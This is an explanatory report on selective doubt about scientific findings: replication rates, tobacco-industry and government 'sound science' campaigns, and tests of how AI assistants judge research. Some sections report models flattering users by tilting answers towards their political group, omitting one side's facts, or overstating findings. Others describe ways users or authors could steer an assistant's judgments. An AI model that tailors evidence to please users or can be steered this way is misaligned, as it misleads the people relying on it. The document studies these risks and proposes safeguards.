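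Guess and Coppock therefore also assigned participants at random to read two reports, each of which could favour deterrence, contradict it or find no clear pattern. On a seven-point scale of belief in deterrence, people who read two favourable reports ended up about one point higher than people who read two unfavourable ones, among both supporters and opponents. In this experiment and two others, on gun control and the minimum wage, 23 of 24 estimated effects went in the direction of the evidence, although some were close to zero.

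Research on bias should face the same checks as any other research, and this paper has been checked. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* recalculates the published numbers from the original data and lists eight corrections, including the number of people in the death penalty experiment (686, not 683). It also notes that a published figure of 93% can't be reproduced exactly, because the analysis used random draws and the code did not set a random seed. Ten new runs gave between 97.7% and 99.6%. None of this changes the original paper's conclusions.

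Other work mostly agrees that people rarely become more extreme after reading evidence against their views. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found, in four studies, substantial bias in how people judged essays on two controversial issues. The polarisation they observed was in the changes that people reported in themselves. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that real polarisation is infrequent. *Confronting Core Issues* describes a tougher test, in which the language model GPT-3 wrote arguments against the political positions each participant cared about most. People moved further from the other side only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic.

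Rating an unwelcome study as worse can also be reasonable. Suppose a supporter of the death penalty is 80% confident that it deters murder, and studies of the question get the right answer 75% of the time. A study that finds deterrence is then 92% likely to be right, while one that finds none is only 43% likely to be right. The supporter should trust the second study less, but reading it should still lower their confidence in deterrence from 80% to 57%. Guess and Coppock's participants did roughly this when they criticised the unwelcome evidence but still moved their views towards it.

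It is harder to excuse someone who uses a general reason for doubt on one side only. "Half of these papers fail to replicate" applies to both death penalty studies if it applies to either. The 1979 experiment gives a hint of how much reasons for doubt can matter. Supporters reported moving 0.7 points against the death penalty after reading only the result of the anti-deterrence study, but 0.7 points in favour after also reading the details and criticisms. When the experiment was repeated, however, supporters hardly moved after reading the result alone, so this part of the finding is uncertain.

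### Deciding that science cannot answer

People who dislike a finding can also deny that science could settle the question. In a 2010 experiment by Geoffrey Munro, described in The Psychologist, participants read abstracts about whether homosexuality is linked to mental illness. Participants agreed more strongly that scientific methods can't answer the question if the abstracts threatened their beliefs. Those participants also became more doubtful that science could answer unrelated questions, such as whether spanking works or herbal supplements affect health.

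Researchers later found similar reactions in experiments on other topics. In one preregistered experiment, 901 German adults read eight short summaries of invented studies comparing acupuncture with massage for back pain. They then rated, from 1 to 6, how much they agreed that science can't show which works better.

| Evidence they read | People who believed in acupuncture | People with no opinion |
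|---|---|---|
| All in favour of acupuncture | 2.68 | 2.95 |
| All in favour of massage | 3.08 | 2.90 |
| Half and half | 3.57 | 3.76 |

Believers doubted science 0.4 points more when the evidence went against them. People with no opinion reacted about equally to the two one-sided sets of evidence, which suggests that the believers' extra doubt came from their beliefs. The experiment covered only acupuncture, so it didn't test Munro's finding that the doubt spreads to other topics.

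Conflicting evidence had an even larger effect, raising doubt by about 0.8 points among people who had no stake in the answer. A failed replication creates conflicting evidence, so a user who hears about one may conclude that nobody can know whether goal-writing helps with anagrams. An assistant can reduce that risk by explaining which of the two studies is stronger and what would settle the question.

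### What news of failed replications does to trust

Wingen's *Trust in Science* reports five online experiments on how replication rates affect trust in psychologists. In the first, 271 people read about the Open Science Collaboration's project and guessed, on average, that 61 of its 100 findings had replicated. People who guessed higher also trusted psychologists more.

In the second experiment, the researchers told each of 269 people that 39, 61 or 83 of the findings had replicated. Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 4.63 among those told 39, 4.94 among those told 61 and 5.26 among those told 83. The gap between the lowest and highest groups was about half a standard deviation, and a third experiment found a gap of almost the same size.

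The researchers then tried to repair the damage. All participants shown in the table read that only 39 findings had replicated, and some also read an explanation or better news.

| Additional information | Trust with it | Trust without it |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology has become more transparent | 4.80 | 4.66 |
| Hidden differences between studies caused the failures | 4.80 | 4.76 |
| Questionable research practices caused the failures | 4.45 | 4.76 |
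| Reforms have since raised the rate to 83 out of 100 | 4.54 | 4.35 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. With about 95 people in each group, the experiments could easily have missed a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely, even from the invented news that the problem had been solved.

Some loss of trust is appropriate, because people expected 61 findings out of 100 to replicate and the rates in the two large psychology projects were 36% and 49%. It is harmful if people also give up on findings that deserve their confidence, but there is less evidence about that. Wingen measured trust with statements such as one about whether the psychological science community does what is right, rather than asking whether a particular effect exists. Schreiner et al. (2024) point out in *Time for an update* that researchers have paid less attention to what people believe about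 the effects themselves.

Experiments, several of which Mede et al. summarise, suggest that replication problems reduce trust in both whole fields and single studies. Anvari and Lakens (2018) found that learning about psychology's low replication rate reduced trust in its past research, including the findings that held up. In a 2020 experiment by Hendriks and colleagues, a failed replication made people rate the study as less credible and its authors as less trustworthy. However, Brohmer, Ceh and colleagues (2024) report in *Facets of Trust in Science* that people can still see researchers as ethical and competent when their results are inconsistent.

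Scientists also doubt some sound findings. Before Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, they asked researchers to predict the results. *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* reports that, on average, 43% of the psychologists thought a given finding was at least as likely to fail as to replicate. Eight of the 21 did fail, so the overall level of doubt was reasonable, but the psychologists also doubted findings that replicated. The same paper warns that general mistrust can devalue unbiased research when readers cannot reliably recognise it.

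Yet when a particular finding fails to replicate, researchers seem to react too little. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) estimates that 228 papers that failed to replicate lost only 14% of their citations on average. Some of the remaining citations may be critical, but a well-powered failed replication should reduce confidence in a finding by far more than 14%. General news about replication may therefore make people doubt sound findings while unsound ones keep much of their influence.

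How journalists describe problems in science also affects trust in scientists. *The effects of media narratives about failures and discoveries in science* reports an experiment in which 4,497 people read different kinds of news story. Stories about problems in science reduced trust in scientists, and stories that described science as broken or in crisis had the most extensive effects. Yotam Ophir, one of the researchers, urged journalists and scientists in an Annenberg Public Policy Center press release to explain that failed replications are part of how science corrects itself.

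Lower trust in science may not change what people do. *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions* describes an experiment that produced a gap in trust of 0.47 standard deviations, about the same as in Wingen's experiments. The research found no evidence that trust affected people's intentions to look after their health. One-off experiments can't show what years of bad news would do, but they are a reason not to assume that every honestly reported replication rate will discourage people from using medicine.

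### How accuracy can improve while bias grows

Suppose two findings each have a 0.5 chance of being true, but a reader gives a credence of 0.9 to the one that supports a policy they like and 0.3 to the one that counts against it.

The expected Brier score for the welcome finding is 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9², or 0.41. For the unwelcome finding, it is 0.5 × 0.7² + 0.5 × 0.3², or 0.29. The average is 0.35, which is better than the 0.41 the reader would have scored by assigning both findings a probability of 0.9.

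| Reader | Welcome finding | Unwelcome finding | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.41 |
| Doubts the unwelcome one | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| Uses the field rate for the unwelcome one only | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Uses the field rate for both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The reader in the first row is too credulous but treats both sides alike. The readers in the next two rows are more accurate but biased. The third reader's credence in the unwelcome finding is exactly right, but they mistakenly leave the welcome finding at 0.9, which someone checking only the unwelcome finding would miss.

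Learning about replication rates can therefore make someone more accurate on average and still give them a more slanted view of the world. If the reader in the second row met ten welcome findings and ten unwelcome ones, they would expect nine of the welcome findings and three of the unwelcome ones to be true, when the right number is five of each.

The slant grows when the findings all concern one question. Suppose ten independent studies test whether a job training programme works, and five find that it does and five that it doesn't. Each result is four times as likely if its conclusion is correct as if it is wrong, so the two sides cancel out, and a reader who began 50% confident that the programme works should stay at 50%. If the reader keeps this ratio of 4 for the studies they like but cuts it to 2 for the others, they multiply the odds of their preferred conclusion by 4⁵ / 2⁵, or 32,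 and end up 97% confident in it. Cutting the ratio to 2 for all ten studies would have left them at 50%.

Average accuracy can't show whether an assistant is encouraging selective doubt. Testers also need to compare how it answers questions about welcome and unwelcome findings that have equally strong evidence. This is especially important because an assistant that tends to agree with its users may raise doubts only when they want it to.

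### Tobacco companies and "sound science"

The tobacco industry used doubt deliberately. A 1969 Brown & Williamson memo contains the phrase "Doubt is our product". In 1993, soon after the US Environmental Protection Agency concluded that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer, Philip Morris and a public relations firm set up The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition. The coalition presented itself as a general campaign for better science and took up other issues, which made its connection to tobacco less obvious.

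Philip Morris also promoted standards for epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, that would have led regulators to disregard any factor that less than doubled a risk. There are reasonable arguments for caution about small risks, because differences in diet or income can easily produce them. But the EPA had estimated that living with a smoker raised the risk of lung cancer by about 19% for American women who had never smoked. A strict threshold would have excluded that finding however many studies supported it.

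The EPA had relied on about thirty studies, many of which were not statistically significant on their own. Independent studies that agree are stronger evidence together than separately, so a campaign that attacks them one at a time can make each look weak without weakening the overall case much.

The tobacco industry did not hold itself to the same standard of openness. *Provide proactive reproducible analysis transparency with every publication* argues that withholding the results of privately funded research delayed scientific debate about tobacco smoke. In 2006, a US federal court found that the major tobacco companies had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking and secondhand smoke.

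A call for sound science can be right even when the people making it have bad motives, and some of the standards the tobacco industry promoted were ordinary good practice. But the industry used them selectively, because Philip Morris already knew which finding it wanted them to exclude.

### The EPA's transparency rule

On 6 January 2021, the EPA published a rule called *Strengthening Transparency in Pivotal Science Underlying Significant Regulatory Actions and Influential Scientific Information*. It covered dose-response data, which show how much harm a substance does at different levels of exposure. When such data were central to a regulation, the agency had to give more weight to studies whose data were public enough for others to check the results. The head of the EPA could grant exceptions.

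Supporters argued that people who pay for a regulation should be able to see the evidence behind it. Air pollution was an important example because reductions in fine particles have made up much of the estimated benefit of all major US federal regulations, and a few long-running studies provided a large part of the evidence. If those studies were wrong, the government could have been imposing huge costs for little gain.

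Critics replied that the studies relied on medical records that the researchers had promised to keep private. One such study, Harvard's Six Cities study, followed about 8,000 adults and found higher death rates in cities with more fine particles. The researchers couldn't publish all the data without breaking their promise, so the rule could have reduced the weight of a major study for a reason unrelated to its quality. Ioannidis, whose 2005 paper had done much to spread doubt about published findings, opposed an earlier version of the rule. He supported data sharing but objected to ignoring research that didn't yet meet that standard.

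The rule also did not test for replication. Public data let others check a study's reproducibility, but they can't show whether a new study would find the same effect. Data can also be checked without being made public. In 2000, the Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and the car industry jointly fund, reported that independent analysts had examined the confidential Six Cities data and largely confirmed the results. Studies of other populations have since linked fine particles to earlier death, which is closer to replication.

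A requirement for public data can also exclude a lot of evidence. In SCORE, authors' data were available for only 24% of papers. The EPA's rule, as worded, treated findings of harm and safety alike. But evidence of harm to people often comes from private medical records, so critics expected the rule to weaken the case for regulation more often than the case against it.

The rule lasted less than four weeks. The EPA had treated it as an internal procedure that could take effect immediately, but on 27 January a federal judge in Montana ruled that it was too substantive for that. On 1 February, at the new administration's request, he struck it down because the legal authority the agency had cited did not cover a substantive rule. He didn't decide whether the policy was good for science.

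### The "gold standard science" order

On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. It directs federal agencies to use and fund science that is, among other things, reproducible, transparent, open about uncertainty, accepting of negative results and subject to unbiased peer review. Agencies must also publish the data and models behind influential scientific information where the law allows.

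Scientists who want to improve replication rates have asked for most of these practices for years. Supporters argue that public decisions affect people who never agreed to rely on a weak study, so officials should base those decisions on work that others can check. The order cites the National Marine Fisheries Service, which used worst-case assumptions about the decline of North Atlantic right whales to justify limits on lobster fishing. In 2023 an appeals court agreed that the agency had mishandled the evidence and ruled against it.

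However, that case did not involve a failed replication, and neither did the order's other main examples, which are a teachers' union's influence on school reopening guidance and a climate scenario that assumes very high coal use. The order cites researchers' belief in a reproducibility crisis as one of its reasons. But no large replication project has sampled climate science or fisheries research, so applying psychology's replication record to those fields would be a reference class mistake.

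Critics object most to who applies the standard. The order puts a senior appointee in each agency in charge of handling alleged violations, with the power to correct scientific information and refer employees for discipline. Brian Nosek, a co-founder of the Center for Open Science, and other scientists warned in a newspaper article that political appointees could use the language of good science to suppress results they disliked. The order also tells agencies to review actions taken between 20 January 2021 and 20 January 2025, the previous president's term. There is no scientific reason to limit the review to those dates if poor science is a general problem.

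The administration's own report on children's health, released the day before the order under the slogan "Make America Healthy Again", gave critics another example. The news site NOTUS found that at least seven of the studies the report cited did not exist. The White House blamed formatting problems and issued a corrected version.

The White House science office published guidance on the order in June 2025 and gave agencies 60 days to report on how they would comply. Several, including the National Institutes of Health, released plans that August. Another executive order that month directed agencies awarding science grants to favour institutions that had successfully adopted gold standard science, so universities could lose money over how officials interpret the term.

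Funding more replications and publishing negative results would help any administration, so the order could improve research even if officials sometimes abuse it. To tell whether they apply it evenly, outsiders would need to know which studies each agency discounted and why, and whether it accepted studies with the same weaknesses when they supported its policy.

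## How assistants treat published findings, and how users can steer them

An assistant could reduce selective doubt or spread it, depending on how well it judges research and how easily users can push it towards the answer they want. In tests from 2025 and 2026, many models overstated findings, and some changed their answers to suit the user. None of these tests included an instruction to start from a field's replication rate, so the evidence on that rule's risks is indirect.

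### Summaries that go further than the study

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. It looked for summaries that made broader claims than the originals by applying a result to a whole category of people, switching from past to present tense, or turning a finding into advice. For example, an abstract might report that students who wrote about a goal solved more anagrams, and the summary might claim that writing about goals improves problem-solving.

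One trial found that two doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them.

Twenty of the 100 original medical abstracts contained a broad claim of this kind. The table shows how many of each model's 100 summaries contained one.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also told the model to avoid inaccuracies |
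|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy backfired for every model except Claude. Across the models, it roughly doubled the odds of a broad claim. Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the originals, although the difference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was close to significant (p = 0.064). Newer models mostly did worse than older ones. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that people who rate answers during training prefer confident, widely applicable ones.

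Some broad claims are justified, but Peters and Chin-Yee did not check which ones the evidence supported. A model could also write "improves" in a summary and still give the claim a probability of 0.6 if asked. But a user who reads only the summary gets something close to a face-value reading. The newest models in the test date from early 2025, so today's assistants may do better or worse.

### Judging the strength of evidence

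In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) tested whether 24 models could weigh medical studies as experts do. They wrote 284 questions based on 100 Cochrane reviews and gave the models the studies behind each review. One question was whether closing a hole in the heart prevents more strokes than drugs do. The models could answer that the outcome was higher, lower or no different, that the effect was uncertain, or that there was too little data. DeepSeek V3 matched the reviewers' conclusions 62% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 60% of the time.

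The models did worst when the reviewers had called an effect uncertain, because they tended to give a definite answer. They were also less accurate when individual studies disagreed with the review's conclusion. DeepSeek V3 answered 92% of questions correctly when every study agreed with the review, but only 41% when none did. Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models lack scepticism towards weak findings. Telling the models to describe each study's design and grade its evidence didn't solve the problem.

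The gap between 92% and 41% probably exaggerates DeepSeek's credulity. The team decided whether a study agreed with the review by asking DeepSeek V3 to answer the question from that study alone. If the model misread a study, the team would have counted that study as disagreeing with the review, and the model would probably also have got the full question wrong.

Models do better at rating one paper at a time. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), which used papers on microbes and cancer, all the models rated the strength of evidence much as specialists did, though Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash were slightly more lenient and GPT-5 was slightly stricter. The models tended to name the same limitations, whereas the specialists differed in which ones they noticed. Asking a second model may therefore add less than asking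 a second specialist.

Some models give the same warning however strong the evidence is. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) had four assistants judge whether an unmeasured factor could explain away various results. To explain away a link between industrial chemicals called PCBs and high blood pressure, the factor would have needed a risk ratio of at least 4.25 with both. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini called this unlikely. For a result about the dementia drug memantine, a ratio of 1.32 would have been enough, and the same three assistants called it highly likely. DeepSeek answered "possibly" for every result. Discounting all results equally like this is hard to call wrong, but it doesn't help anyone tell a strong result from a weak one.

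Polzak and colleagues did not vary sample size separately from other features of the studies. To isolate its effect, researchers could show an assistant two versions of the anagram abstract that differ only in sample size (80 or 800 students) and the corresponding p-value.

### Confidence and base rates

Models can also err by being too sceptical. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models biological hypotheses, such as that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in a type of cancer cell. The models read up to 16 results from other experiments, some closely related and some not, then estimated the probability that a direct test would support the hypothesis. The researchers chose the hypotheses so that half were supported.

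Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 and 0.74. But their Brier scores were no better than 0.25, the score for answering 0.5 every time, because their probabilities were too low.

The models may have started with low probabilities that were sensible in general but didn't fit the test. Most drugs don't noticeably affect most genes, so a low starting probability would often be right in an ordinary laboratory.

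Igoe and colleagues then told the models to use a prior of 0.5, the true rate in the test. This is the closest any of these studies came to testing a field prior. The instruction slightly improved the models' calibration but worsened their ranking. The models may have moved their answers towards 0.5 and lost some of the differences between strong and weak hypotheses. An assistant told to start from 49% could do the same, and would then apply something closer to a flat field discount than its developers intended.

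Training worked better than instructions. The team trained an open model, Qwen3, on the outcomes of past experiments, and the most accurate version had a Brier score of 0.177. When they left one of the three areas of biology out of the training, the model stayed calibrated in that area but lost its ability to rank hypotheses there. Developers might therefore be able to teach an assistant roughly how confident to be in general, but to teach it which findings to trust, they would need replication outcomes from each field, which few fields have.

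All the models also overreacted to new evidence. The untrained Qwen3, answering without a reasoning step, overreacted most. When it multiplied the odds of a hypothesis by 10 after reading a result, the outcomes justified multiplying them by only about 1.35. The order of the evidence also affected the answers, so a user could shift an answer slightly by choosing which study to paste first.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) likewise found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update their beliefs during a conversation. Developers could avoid some of these errors by having the assistant do the calculation in code, but it would still have to choose the right inputs.

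An assistant might apply a field's replication rate itself, yet criticise a reader for doing the same. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), two models used base rates fairly accurately in a scenario about doctors and nurses, then judged a person who reasoned the same way to be incompetent and immoral. The scenario did not involve research, so applying the result to published findings is an extrapolation.

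Researchers studying how models weigh evidence have begun to include newer models. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) covers GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5.

### Answers that change with the user

An assistant is sycophantic if it agrees with users at the expense of accuracy. Most research on sycophancy is about matters of opinion rather than questions with checkable answers, according to *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026). Sycophancy is also tricky to measure, because a user's message can contain real evidence, as *BASIL* (2025) points out. An assistant should lower its credence in the original result if a user reports running the anagram experiment with 200 students and finding no effect, but not if the user only calls self-help advice nonsense.

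*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested whether models back away from settled science when a user sounds doubtful. Three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, gave 135,000 answers about climate change, vaccines and evolution to users whose messages ranged from neutral to strongly sceptical. None of the models started treating both sides as equally credible. On climate change, Llama used almost three times as many phrases asserting the consensus when the user was strongly sceptical. Qwen used somewhat more, and Mistral hardly changed.

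The models were less steady in other conditions. Llama's corrections of vaccine myths became slightly weaker when the user was sceptical. After five turns of pressure from a user, Llama became less firm about climate facts but corrected climate myths more firmly. Most of these shifts were small. In the single-turn tests, ratings of the answers on a 0-to-3 scale barely changed, so Cheon relied mainly on counts of phrases. These models are much smaller than the assistants most people use, and defending a consensus is different from judging one new paper.

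Political identity has a clearer effect, at least on policy questions. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models short news items based on 450 policy dilemmas. Sometimes they added a description of the user's political group, an opinion from the user, or both. Three models, two of which were among the 13 tested, then rated each answer from −10 (far left) to 10 (far right).

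All 13 models moved towards the views they associated with the user's group, even when the user had expressed no opinion. Kimi K2.5's shifts towards right-leaning and left-leaning groups differed by 15.8 points. For Llama 3.3 70B, the difference was only 4.6 points with group labels but 10.3 points with stated opinions. Kimi moved away from stated opinions, so a test that used only opinions would have missed its sensitivity to identity.

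The share of answers that omitted one side's facts or arguments also rose, from 9% to 20% when the model knew the user's group and to 28% when it knew the user's opinion. An assistant that did this with research could mention a small sample when the user disliked the finding and omit it when the user approved, without stating anything false.

Fu and colleagues' prompt may have encouraged tailored answers, because it described the user's background and asked the model for an opinion. They argue, however, that real conversations could produce larger shifts, since users can keep pressing the model for a different answer. The news items were about policy, so the results don't show that a user's politics changes how a model judges a study.

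The best evidence that instructions can change how a model rates research comes from sociology. *Can ChatGPT be a good follower of academic paradigms?* (Thelwall, Schroeder and Dhanda, 2025) had ChatGPT score 1,490 articles from competing schools of thought. ChatGPT gave an article the highest score when told to follow the article's own school, and the lowest when told to devalue that school and follow the rival one. ChatGPT followed its instructions, but a user could give similar ones and share only the score.

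Models may not favor one side unless the user prompts them to. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), ten models with no assigned persona did not appear to show the motivated reasoning that people do.

Researchers could test a field discount more directly with pairs of abstracts that report equally strong evidence for opposite conclusions. They would describe the user as liberal, conservative or neither, and in half of the conversations they would tell the assistant to start from the field's replication rate. They would need to compare the assistant's credences for findings the user would welcome and findings the user would not, because the instruction could bring the average credence close to the field's rate and still widen the gap between the two.

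### Asking for a discount only on unwelcome studies

The simplest way for a user to exploit a field discount is to request the replication rate for a finding they dislike and an ordinary summary of one they like. If the assistant overgeneralises, as most of the models Peters and Chin-Yee tested did, the summary will also make the finding sound stronger than the paper did.

One safeguard is for the assistant to adjust findings on both sides of a dispute in the same way, whether or not the user asks. This is hard because one side often relies on studies that found no effect, and the main replication rates cover only positive claims. Suppose one study of 80 people finds that a pesticide causes headaches, with p = 0.04, and another study of 80 people finds no significant difference. If the assistant discounts only the positive finding, it favours whoever wants to believe the pesticide is safe.

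An assistant would treat positive and negative studies alike if it reported the positive study's chance of replicating and the negative study's power, meaning its chance of detecting a real effect. If that power was only 20%, the negative result should lower a credence of 0.50 in the effect to just 0.46.

This makes the answer longer and requires a search for studies that the user didn't ask about. Some users would find this irritating, especially if they only wanted help reading one abstract. The assistant might also pick a weak study to represent the other side, and equal treatment can lead to false balance. If six good studies support a conclusion and one contradicts it, applying the same discount to all seven should still leave the conclusion much more likely than not. With a likelihood ratio of 2 for each study, even odds would become 32 to 1 in its favour.

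The assistant could also judge the study before considering the user's views. Fu and colleagues mention proposals for "self-blinding", in which a model answers a version of the question without the details that might bias it. This would make answers slower and more expensive, and could remove useful information, such as the user's own failed attempt to repeat the experiment.

Neither safeguard can make people ask about findings they like, so a user can still come away with a slanted view.

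### Choosing the field

A user can also pick the reference class that gives the answer they want. Someone who wants to dismiss the anagram study can call it social psychology and quote the 2015 project's 25% replication rate, while a defender can quote SCORE's 49% for psychology or the 2015 project's 47% for main effects.

A fixed public table of rates would limit this. For each rate, it would need to list the project, the dates of the papers, the number of findings and the definition of success. The definition matters because SCORE's rates ranged from 29% to 75% across its 13 definitions. The table would also need a rule for assigning papers to fields, such as using the journal's subject category instead of the user's description.

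Partial pooling would make the choice of field matter less. If the table's maintainers gave the overall rate the weight of 100 extra papers, SCORE's rate for education would fall from 63.1% to about 51%, and its rate for economics would rise from 42.5% to about 48%. A user who called an economics paper education research would then raise the prior on its claims by only about three points.

But pooling could hide real differences between fields, and a table of replication rates that most assistants used would give a lot of power to whoever maintained it. Universities, journals and governments would have reasons to lobby over its categories. The rates would become outdated, as SCORE's newest papers are from 2018, and the table would have to leave chemistry and many other fields blank. Critics could also quote its official-looking numbers against a whole field.

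### Presenting a settled conclusion as one study

A user who wants to cast doubt on the link between smoking and lung cancer could paste in one paper that supports it, ask how often papers like this replicate, and post the answer online. This might work even on an assistant that defends the consensus against open challenges, because it seems like an innocent question about a single paper.

To prevent this, the assistant should first check whether other research supports the same conclusion, and let that evidence override the field rate. Suppose all the studies together put the odds at 1,000 to 1 in favour of a conclusion, and one of them contributed a likelihood ratio of 4. If that study were worthless, the odds would fall to 250 to 1, and the probability of the conclusion would drop only from 99.9% to 99.6%. The assistant could tell the user that the paper might not replicate but that the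 conclusion hardly depends on it.

This safeguard needs a good literature search, and a large literature can still be wrong. Bartoš and colleagues found that correcting for publication bias greatly weakened the evidence in a typical economics meta-analysis. An assistant that always deferred to the number of supporting papers would miss such problems, and might dismiss a user who had found a real flaw shared by all the studies. It should check whether the studies are independent and whether anyone has corrected for bias.

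Conversely, a user can describe one weak study as "what the science says" so that the assistant treats it as a consensus. A search for other studies would help here too.

### Quoting the number without the reason

Suppose the assistant tells a user that the anagram result has about a one in four chance of being significant again in a study of the same size. The user could post that "AI gives this study a 25% chance of being true", which is a different claim. Under van Zwet and Gelman's prior, the effect has roughly a 90% chance of going in the reported direction.

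The assistant can make this kind of misquotation harder by stating the reported evidence and the adjustment separately. It could say that the goal writers solved 1.4 more anagrams (p = 0.04), which is weak evidence of a benefit. It could add that significant results tend to be exaggerated, so the true gain is probably closer to 0.85, and that a repeat with another eighty students would reach significance about one time in four. A later reader who disagreed with the adjustment could still see the original result and make their own.

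The drawback is that a user who wanted one number gets several, and might pick whichever they prefer. They could also crop the context out of a screenshot. Putting each probability in the same sentence as the event it describes would help, so that the assistant never writes "one in four" without "in a repeat of the same size". Developers should test such wording before relying on it, because Peters and Chin-Yee's request for accuracy backfired.

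### Authors who write for the assistant

Researchers could also game a field discount. If assistants trusted cognitive psychology more than social psychology, the anagram researchers could describe goal-writing as a "cognitive intervention" and submit the paper to a different journal. A fixed table that relied on journal categories wouldn't prevent this, although pooled rates would reduce the benefit.

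Authors may gain from presentation too. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) describes earlier research in which AI reviewers favoured well-known authors and elite institutions and were influenced by the formatting of titles. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) mentions that ChatGPT-4o mini tended to score library research about students and libraries lower. It adds that there is still no proof of bias, because those papers may have been weaker. These studies measured scores for quality, not the chance of replication, but an assistant that relied on similar impressions would be open to the same influences.

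Letting strong study evidence override the field rate would reduce the gain from relabelling a paper. The assistant would give the anagram study about a one in four chance of a significant result if repeated, whether the authors called it social or cognitive psychology. It would give a similar study with a tiny p-value a much higher chance. But this would increase the reward for manipulating the evidence. By Vu and Faridani's estimates, researchers who tried several analyses until p fell from 0.05 to 0.01 would raise the predicted chance of replication from 0.22 to 0.37.

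The assistant should therefore give the most weight to features that outsiders can check. *Kurate* (Vowels and Cummins, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to compare a clinical study with its registration and protocol. It links each judgment to the passage behind it, so a reader can see why a paper received a low grade. The most common problems it found concerned statistical power, selective reporting and whether researchers had planned their analyses in advance.

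An assistant using such a system couldn't simply take an author's word that a study was preregistered, and a user who disliked the paper couldn't lower its grade just by complaining. But many studies outside medicine have no registration or protocol to compare the paper with. An assistant that treated a missing document as a sign of poor work would penalise older papers and fields where registration is rare.

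### What developers' rules say

AI companies publish general rules that bear on these problems. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Honesty is one of the Model Spec's five values, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that this includes being truthful about uncertainty.

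An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) told models to explain how much support each view has and, to avoid sycophancy, to keep the facts in an answer the same however the user phrases the question. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the October 2026 revision similar in philosophy and practice to the version it replaced.

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out Anthropic's rules for Claude. They want Claude's confidence to match the evidence, even if that sometimes conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. They also want it to give balanced information on contested questions but speak plainly when the evidence is clear. Under these rules, Claude could doubt a weak study that a government agency had endorsed, or defend a strong one that an agency had rejected for political reasons.

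OpenAI leaves more of the decision to the user. Mowshowitz explains that users can explicitly override many of the Spec's principles, and that a model should warn people about a bad choice but let them make it. A user who insisted on only the field rate might get it, along with a warning that it ignores the study's own evidence. That respects the user's choice, but the user could easily leave out the warning when quoting the number.

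Both companies want their models to be honest about uncertainty, but that aim doesn't specify what probability a model should start from. One developer could start from SCORE's 49% replication rate and another could ignore replication rates, and both could believe they were meeting it. Only comparing the models' probabilities with actual outcomes would show which model was better calibrated.

Both companies also test whether their models follow the rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests for an earlier version of OpenAI's Spec. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports tests of whether six models gave opposing political viewpoints equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Either company could add tests that use pairs of equally strong studies with opposite conclusions, and check that a model discounts both by the same amount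 regardless of who is asking.
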